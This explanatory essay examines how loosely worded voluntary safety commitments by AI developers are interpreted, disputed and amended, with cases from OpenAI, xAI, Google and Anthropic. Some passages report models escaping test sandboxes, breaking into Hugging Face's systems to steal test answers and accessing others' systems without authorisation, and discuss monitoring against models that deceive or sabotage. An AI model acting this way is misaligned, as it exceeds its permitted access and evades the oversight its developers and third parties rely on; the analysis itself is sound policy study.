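# Interpreting and Enforcing Vaguely Worded Voluntary Commitments by AI Developers

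## What have AI developers promised, and in what ways is the wording vague?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made public promises about safety since at least 2018. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to guard them against theft, to let outsiders check the work and, in some circumstances, to stop. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which are public promises a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it to. In the United States, they fill a gap in federal law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation and that President Trump opposes it. However, California and a few other jurisdictions now require some developers to publish safety policies.

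### The promises

Some commitments are pledges to governments. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The first commitment was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Others covered the security of unreleased models, the labelling of AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do. The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

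Ten months later, at a summit the South Korean and British governments held in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international, with members such as Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and on paper it promised much more. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. The framework had to set thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the developer must apply a stated safeguard or pause. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

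Safety frameworks were already in use by then. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly. The developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, tests for it, and bases a safeguard on the result. All three companies have since amended their frameworks.

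Developers have also made free-standing promises, which belong to no programme and often consist of a sentence or two in a longer document. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". People usually call this the "merge and assist" clause, though it doesn't contain the word "merge". In July 2023 OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. (Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models.) Although the pledge gave a percentage, only OpenAI knew the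 total, so nobody outside the company could work out how much compute it had promised.

These texts are at least public. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that rests on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the framework was still unpublished three months later, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to release it. Outsiders cannot dispute what the framework means until they can read it.

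### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest pledge to a government is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", dated 29 September 2026. Trump posted its two pages, one of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six executives who signed with him: Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Amazon and Microsoft, which both took part in 2023, are not on the list.

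The signatories agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", quoted at length in ANI's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The bottom layer consists of "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", where alignment means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. These controls apply during both training and deployment and cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Recent incidents prompted that last clause. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

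The second layer, above the controls, is an internal team that each company must "empower" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third layer is a partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls operate as intended. The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everyone below and oversees the fixes.

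The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. They were noncommittal about legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their firmer statement about their own obligation, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law came to require it.

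The Accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of what it promised, and it names no enforcer. Duball found that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino found that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to "a constitution" while praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The comparison is odd because the American constitution has courts that apply it and a procedure for changing it, and the Accord has neither. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

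Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In October the task force told companies that they should report incidents and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The quoted warning specified no penalty, and the Accord itself contained no dates, so for two months companies had no deadline to meet.

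That changed on 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published deadlines. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI and took its place among the six. The table compares the deadlines with the September text, using the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the quotations in a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

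| Layer | Accord, 29 September 2026 | Milestones, 3 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | "robust internal controls" on capabilities and alignment | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | "empower an internal team" to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside check | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 |
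| Board | An independent committee that oversees and receives reports | "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording also changed between September and December. A company that "will aim to" convene its board committee keeps its word if it tries and fails. The December phrase about auditors omits "independent". The September controls had to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the passage Reuters quoted, the December wording is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This drops "hack" and replaces "unintended" with "unexpected", which is a different test. A developer whose models have broken out of test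 environments all summer may well expect another breakout without intending one. An official may well have been paraphrasing in a hurry and meant nothing by the change, but the Accord has no rule for deciding which version governs.

### Open texture

Some of this vagueness is nobody's fault. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, on which competent speakers agree, and a penumbra of debatable cases, which knowing the language does not settle and somebody has to decide. He borrowed the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" for the way general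 words leave some unforeseen cases undecided.

Hart gave two reasons why drafting cannot remove vagueness. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not pictured. In his example, whoever banned vehicles was weighing quiet and safety against the convenience of drivers, and had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. The rule's aim in that case remains unsettled until a toy car turns up and someone has to make a new decision.

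The Accord's phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" is vague in the same way as "vehicle". A firm with no other business with the developer, full access to its systems and freedom to report what it finds clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers a non-profit group that gets two weeks of access to the finished model, an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services, or a government institute that tests only for chemical weapons knowledge. In September 2026 there was no settled profession of AI auditing whose customs could clarify the phrase, as accounting customs do when a statute mentions an audit of a company's books.

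The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected to Hart's account in 1958. He imagined local patriots mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet one hesitates to say that the rule against vehicles in the park forbids it. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in supposedly easy cases. His argument is useful for voluntary commitments up to a point, because companies often state a purpose. The Accord's signatories wrote that they should develop the technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and an auditor whom the public had no reason to trust would fit poorly with that purpose, whatever the word "independent" covers. But the stated purposes are broad, and they are in tension with one another, since most developers say they want both to be safe and to be at the frontier.

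### Five sources of looseness

Even a careful drafter who wanted to be bound would have trouble with open texture. The texts above are also loose in other ways, several of which their drafters chose.

The most familiar kind of unclear wording is a vague term such as "robust". Controls can be more or less robust, and no point on the scale separates the robust ones from the rest. A developer with no monitoring at all would fail to meet a commitment to robust controls on any reading. But only cases at the bottom of the scale are this clear, and the disputes that matter will be about systems that catch some problems and miss others.

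Ambiguity differs from vagueness, though people often confuse them. An ambiguous text has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be clear. One example is the promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If "in unintended ways" applies only to "access", the companies promised that their models will not hack at all. If it also applies to "hack", a model may hack when somebody intends it to, for instance when a bank hires a security firm to attack the bank's own network. The grammar permits both readings, but the second is probably the sensible one, given how many customers buy AI for this kind of security work.

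A more consequential ambiguity in the 2023 commitments concerned which models they covered. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". "Current" could mean as of July 2023, since the text listed models from that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On that reading, nearly every major model since has been covered. It could also mean as of each model's release, in which case these commitments did not cover a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. A date would have resolved this ambiguity, but more precise engineering terms would not have.

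A third source of vagueness is the discretion that the text leaves to the company. At Seoul, the signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society, and each company decides whether that exception applies. The Accord's milestone for January 2027 similarly requires each company to have minimum internal standards in place, but nothing in the published terms prevents a company from deciding for itself what the minimum is. A critic who thinks a company's controls are weak can argue that "robust" means more than that. It is harder to argue that a company has broken an "as appropriate" clause, because the clause refers to the company's own judgement. Lawyers call the extreme case an illusory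 promise, which is worded as a promise but leaves the speaker free to perform or not.

Other clauses depend on what third parties do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. A serious argument for such clauses is that if a rival has already released the dangerous capability, a developer that holds back alone gives up its market and may protect nobody. The argument against them is that if every developer has one, each developer's restraint depends on the restraint of the others, and a single defection, or the mere belief that one has occurred, can free all of them to loosen their requirements.

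The Charter clause depends on others even more. It applies only when another project is close to building AGI, and OpenAI would have to judge how close that project is and whether it is "value-aligned", presumably from outside and without seeing the rival's best results. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but said it would work out the specifics case by case. The promise is conditional, its terms are vague, and OpenAI decides how they apply, so it is hard to imagine an observer ever being able to say with confidence that the duty had begun.

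Last, a company may reserve the right to amend its policy. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, it called the document exploratory and wrote that "we expect it to evolve significantly". Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Companies need this power because a policy written around the tests of 2023 would be close to useless now. But it also makes precise wording elsewhere in the document less binding than it seems, since even an exact threshold may hold only until the next version.

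### Meaning, breach and remedy

Arguments about these commitments often go wrong because people are answering different questions. Some are asking what a promise means, others whether the company broke it, which is largely a question of fact, and others whether anyone can do something about it. The answer to the last question depends on the law or, where the law offers no remedy, on customers, employees, investors and the press.

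In the White House's wording, the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The date could apply to either the hiring or the monitoring. If one of the six signatories announced a contract with an auditing firm on 31 December 2026, but the firm's staff would not start until April, the company would be on time under the first reading and three months late under the second. Inspecting the company's offices would not settle this dispute, because it is about what the commitment means. Even if everyone agreed that a signed contract was enough, they could still disagree about the facts, for example if a former employee said that the company had signed the contract on 9 January and backdated it. The facts may be hard to establish, since under the Accord the auditors and the internal team report to a committee of the company's own board. If the company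 admitted to the backdating, it would clearly have broken its promise, but the Accord contains no penalty and gives no one a right to complain.

Vague wording does not by itself make a promise unenforceable. Courts regularly enforce vague language: negligence law is based on "reasonable care", and commercial contracts often require "best efforts". A judge who had to apply "robust internal controls" could hear experts, look at what other developers do and reach a decision, much as judges do in cases about hospitals or banks. More precise wording would make such a case easier to predict and less expensive to bring, but it would not by itself make a promise legally enforceable.

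## Who decides what a commitment means when its wording is disputed?

The company that wrote a commitment usually decides first what it means, and often nobody else can overrule it. A dispute over an OpenAI coding model in February 2026 is unusually easy to follow because OpenAI had published both the rule and its reasons for thinking the rule did not apply.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work through long tasks with little help. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three sets of hacking tests that the company used as warning signs.

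OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The framework's table of safeguards has four entries for High cybersecurity. One requires OpenAI to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in place "for large-scale internal deployment", and cites Appendix C.2, which describes what those safeguards could be.

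Safeguards against misalignment protect people from the model itself, rather than from criminals who might use it. A model working inside OpenAI could deceive the staff, sabotage their research or copy itself outside the company. OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but it monitored the model's work only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the clause applied, the monitoring would therefore not have been enough to meet it.

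OpenAI answered in a note late in the system card. "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous", it wrote, because readers could take it to require these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

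OpenAI then had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It wrote that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for the capability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an AI agent completes by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxies and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

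The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and so violating SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the idea that the rule was unclear, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project itself, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter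 on AI, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Which reading do the words favour?

OpenAI's best evidence is in the table's risk column, where it wrote that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get around its sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) and monitoring could compromise its ability to track all other risks. No other passage in that row describes a model acting against its developer, so this is presumably the risk that the misalignment safeguards address. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first asking how a risk could come about. If the risk requires long-range autonomy, a model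 without it does not need the safeguards. Fuller, who thought readers rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases, might well have sided with OpenAI.

There is also evidence that the ambiguity existed before it became convenient for OpenAI. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. In a footnote, he tried to work out how long-range autonomy fitted in and found the result "confusing". Stein-Perlman is a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no reason to read the framework in its favour.

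The rest of the text mostly supports reading the requirement as applying whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. The autonomy condition is in the column that describes the risk, whereas the requirement is in the column that lists the safeguards. Some entries in the safeguards column have their own conditions: OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A drafter could easily have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" there too.

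OpenAI's reading also makes the clause largely redundant. A second table in the framework covers capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, including long-range autonomy. The response listed there is a misalignment safeguards report, required if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories", one of which is cybersecurity. So a model that is both autonomous and High in cybersecurity would need a report anyway. On the critics' reading, the two provisions have different purposes, because cyber capability triggers the safeguards by itself and the other categories do so only in combination with autonomy. This argument isn't conclusive, since OpenAI labelled that column "Potential response" and may not have meant it as a firm rule.

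The strongest evidence against OpenAI is in Appendix C.2, which the disputed clause cites. There OpenAI lists five claims and says that one or more of them will suffice to show that a model is safe enough from misalignment. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. So the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model lacks that capability.

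A harmless model passes on either reading, but the readings have different consequences when nobody knows whether the model is autonomous. If the rule applies only to autonomous models, a company without good tests can say that it has seen no autonomy and treat the rule as inapplicable. If lack of autonomy is a way of satisfying the rule, the company has to demonstrate it, and OpenAI had just admitted that it had no robust way to do so.

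OpenAI's two definitions also overlap. The company defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High threat, "e.g., a cyberattack". One of the two routes to a High cyber rating is automating end-to-end attacks, which is nearly the same ability. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached this level of automation. It is hard to see how the company could be unsure about that but confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, unless it was thinking of attacks too short to count as long-range.

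The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model better at sabotage than earlier ones and noted that this might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. In other Irregular tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

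The wording supports the critics' reading, though less clearly than Calvin claimed. OpenAI's reading is a reasonable account of the safeguard's purpose, but it fits the text poorly. Even if that reading is right, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own staff's judgement when it decided to release the model.

### Five months later

Critics could now hold OpenAI to its own explanation. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards were now required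 even on OpenAI's reading.

The breach also started an argument about the "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this threshold in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he admitted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. The second is to devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal. This criterion doesn't mention severity, so a dispute over it would be about whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

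OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said that a review was under way. It later wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, then designated a newer model, Astra, as the company's first Critical model. Astra had played no part in the breach. A company that interprets its own rules will not always choose the reading that suits it. But outsiders couldn't test the two decisions against each other, since OpenAI held most of the evidence for both.

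### Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 3 Deep Think

A precise number does not prevent this sort of dispute. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure states things it otherwise treats as false. About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%.

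AI Lab Watch spotted the breach in xAI's own documents, and The Information then reported it. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of violating the policy "quietly". xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The disagreement was about which models the threshold covered, and nobody disputed the score or the threshold itself.

xAI's argument isn't silly. MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and somebody who wants a bug fixed may not care much whether the model would tell lies about other subjects. But if xAI thought coding models were different, it could have written the exception into a policy it had published only days earlier. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control may be greater for a coding agent, which takes actions on a computer, than for a chatbot. On that view the purpose of the limit is a reason to apply it to Grok Code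 Fast 1.

The Google dispute began with a vague phrase and turned into an argument about facts. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. An increase of that size is surely "material" in the ordinary sense of the word, though one could argue that a better score on abstract puzzles doesn't matter for, say, biological weapons.

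When the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a second question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported the launch. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

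If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong, or at least misleading. The second answer could still be true, and the clause as she quotes it is a promise to evaluate, which a company can keep without publishing anything. Whether Google broke that promise depends on which model was running during those seven days and what tests staff had done on it. Outsiders had no way to find out either of those things.

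### Who has a say

Several bodies inside and outside the companies help interpret these policies. The table lists their powers under OpenAI's 2025 framework, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force from April 2026), and Google DeepMind's framework.

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Decide whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear; recommend safeguards | Management appoints the members for one-year terms and can act without them |
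| OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate | Make all final decisions on deployment and accept any remaining risk | The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" | Shares the final decision on risk reports with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve or refuse a risk report that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose | Learn of other reports after management has approved them |
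| Google's internal councils | Review the company's response when a model reaches a threshold | Belong to the company |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Publish a critique of a risk report | Cannot block a release; Anthropic selects them |
| Watchdogs | Publish accusations and complain to officials | Depend on what companies disclose |

OpenAI foresaw that it might be unclear whether its framework covers a model, and it gave the Safety Advisory Group the final decision in those cases. It made no similar provision for other kinds of unclear wording. Nobody disputed that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex, but there was a dispute about what a safeguard clause required. OpenAI hadn't assigned that question to anyone in particular, so it fell under management's general power to make final decisions. The Safety Advisory Group can't stall those decisions, since OpenAI wrote that it "does not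 have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Even the thresholds involve judgement, because OpenAI's staff combine test results with what the company calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its newer document for complying with California's law, describes almost the same method. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the Preparedness Framework's wording requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

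It has also become harder to tell who makes these judgements at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that engineers can end up ignoring a central risk team's warnings. But people who work in the teams that build a product may find it harder to call for a delay.

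Anthropic is more explicit and gives a named officer the job of interpreting its policy. Staff who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously and can choose a recipient other than that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one of the available recipients must be a board member. These protections all operate within the company.

Anthropic's policy also involves outsiders more than OpenAI's does. Under OpenAI's framework, third parties evaluate a model or its safeguards if OpenAI decides the deployment warrants it. Anthropic has committed to a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information, including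 complaints about Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leaders or the Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The reviewers judge how well the company has reasoned about risk and have no authority to rule on what the policy means.

A separate reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that the responsible officer had never signed off on a deployment, but a sign-off based on a strained reading of the policy would probably be outside the reviewer's remit.

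Watchdogs can interpret a policy however they want, but they work from published documents. AI Lab Watch caught xAI because the company had disclosed the score, and the Midas Project's case against OpenAI relied on a note in OpenAI's own system card. A company that publishes less gives its critics less to use. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes a similar point about containment failures. When it was published, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any, but that doesn't mean other developers had none. Groups that grade companies on safety, as the Future of Life Institute does twice a year, have to be careful not to give companies better grades for disclosing less.

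### Interpretation by the author, after the fact

Companies normally interpret their own policies, since their staff have to apply them every day, and usually nobody disagrees. This becomes a problem when a company announces an interpretation after it knows what it would lose under the alternative.

By February 2026 OpenAI had a finished model and strong competitors. Under the critics' reading, it would have had to delay internal use until better safeguards were ready, and such safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that a stricter monitoring system, introduced after the Hugging Face breach, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Costs like these can influence a close call even when everyone acts in good faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said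 that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, who quotes him, Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but his account is insider evidence that the pressure exists.

Outsiders also can't verify what a company intended. OpenAI may well have meant in April 2025 what it said in February 2026 that it had meant. Drafting notes would help to show this, as would an earlier case in which it had applied the rule the same way. But there was no earlier case, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. In law, a drafter's private intention usually counts for less than it did here. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and under consumer protection law, a claim's meaning depends on how a reasonable customer would have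 understood it.

A late interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment. Under its framework, OpenAI sends proposed changes to the Safety Advisory Group for review and a recommendation. If OpenAI had added the words "and long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column in January 2026, people could have compared the two versions and asked why it was narrowing the rule just before a launch. Instead, it announced the narrower rule in the system card for the model that benefited from it. OpenAI would reply that it was explaining the rule, not changing it. That may be true, but readers can't tell from the text whether they are seeing an honest clarification or an undeclared amendment.

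The best argument for letting companies interpret their own commitments is that they know the most about their systems. OpenAI's engineers know how GPT-5.3-Codex behaves, what their monitoring can catch and why they worried about autonomy. They can't publish some of this, since a detailed account of the safeguards would help attackers. An outsider who has only the commitment's text may insist on a safeguard that doesn't help with a particular model and takes staff away from more important work. Even Gallagher, who thinks self-policing has failed, grants that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they understood their systems best and regulators couldn't keep up.

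This defence is stronger when the dispute is about what a model can do or what a safeguard is for, which insiders are well placed to judge. They have less of an advantage on what a published sentence means, since anyone can read it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the most important factual question was whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Its staff could probably still guess better than anyone else, but that is a weak reason to give them the final word.

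The companies' knowledge is also a reason to hear from them before someone else decides, as courts hear from engineers in a case about a faulty bridge. Anthropic takes a similar position in its own policy, writing that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and "determine which such arguments are adequate". Gallagher points out that no independent body existed to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model shipped.

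## Can a developer rewrite or withdraw its commitment?

Yes, and developers warn readers that they may. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the fifth, it dropped the first version's best-known promise, which was to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. In practice, nobody outside Anthropic's own governing bodies had to agree to the change. Whether reserving the right to amend a commitment legally frees a company from it is a question of contract law.

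### The pause clause from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards were inadequate, with no exception for ordinary competition. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but said that even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

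The clause was based on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model with certain dangerous abilities needed ASL-3 safeguards, a more dangerous one needed ASL-4, and so on. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels "largely undefined" until it knew more. It had also committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025 as unnecessary complexity. A promise to stop until the next set of safeguards is ready is hard to apply if nobody has to say in advance what would trigger it.

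Version 2.0 had already loosened some of the policy's requirements in October 2024. Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically stricter safeguards. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The central promise remained, and in May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

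### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Binding on Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
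| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" them |
| Plans for future safeguards | Non-binding descriptions | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, "not hard commitments" |
| Reports | Capability and safeguards reports (from 2024) | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full published review, if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

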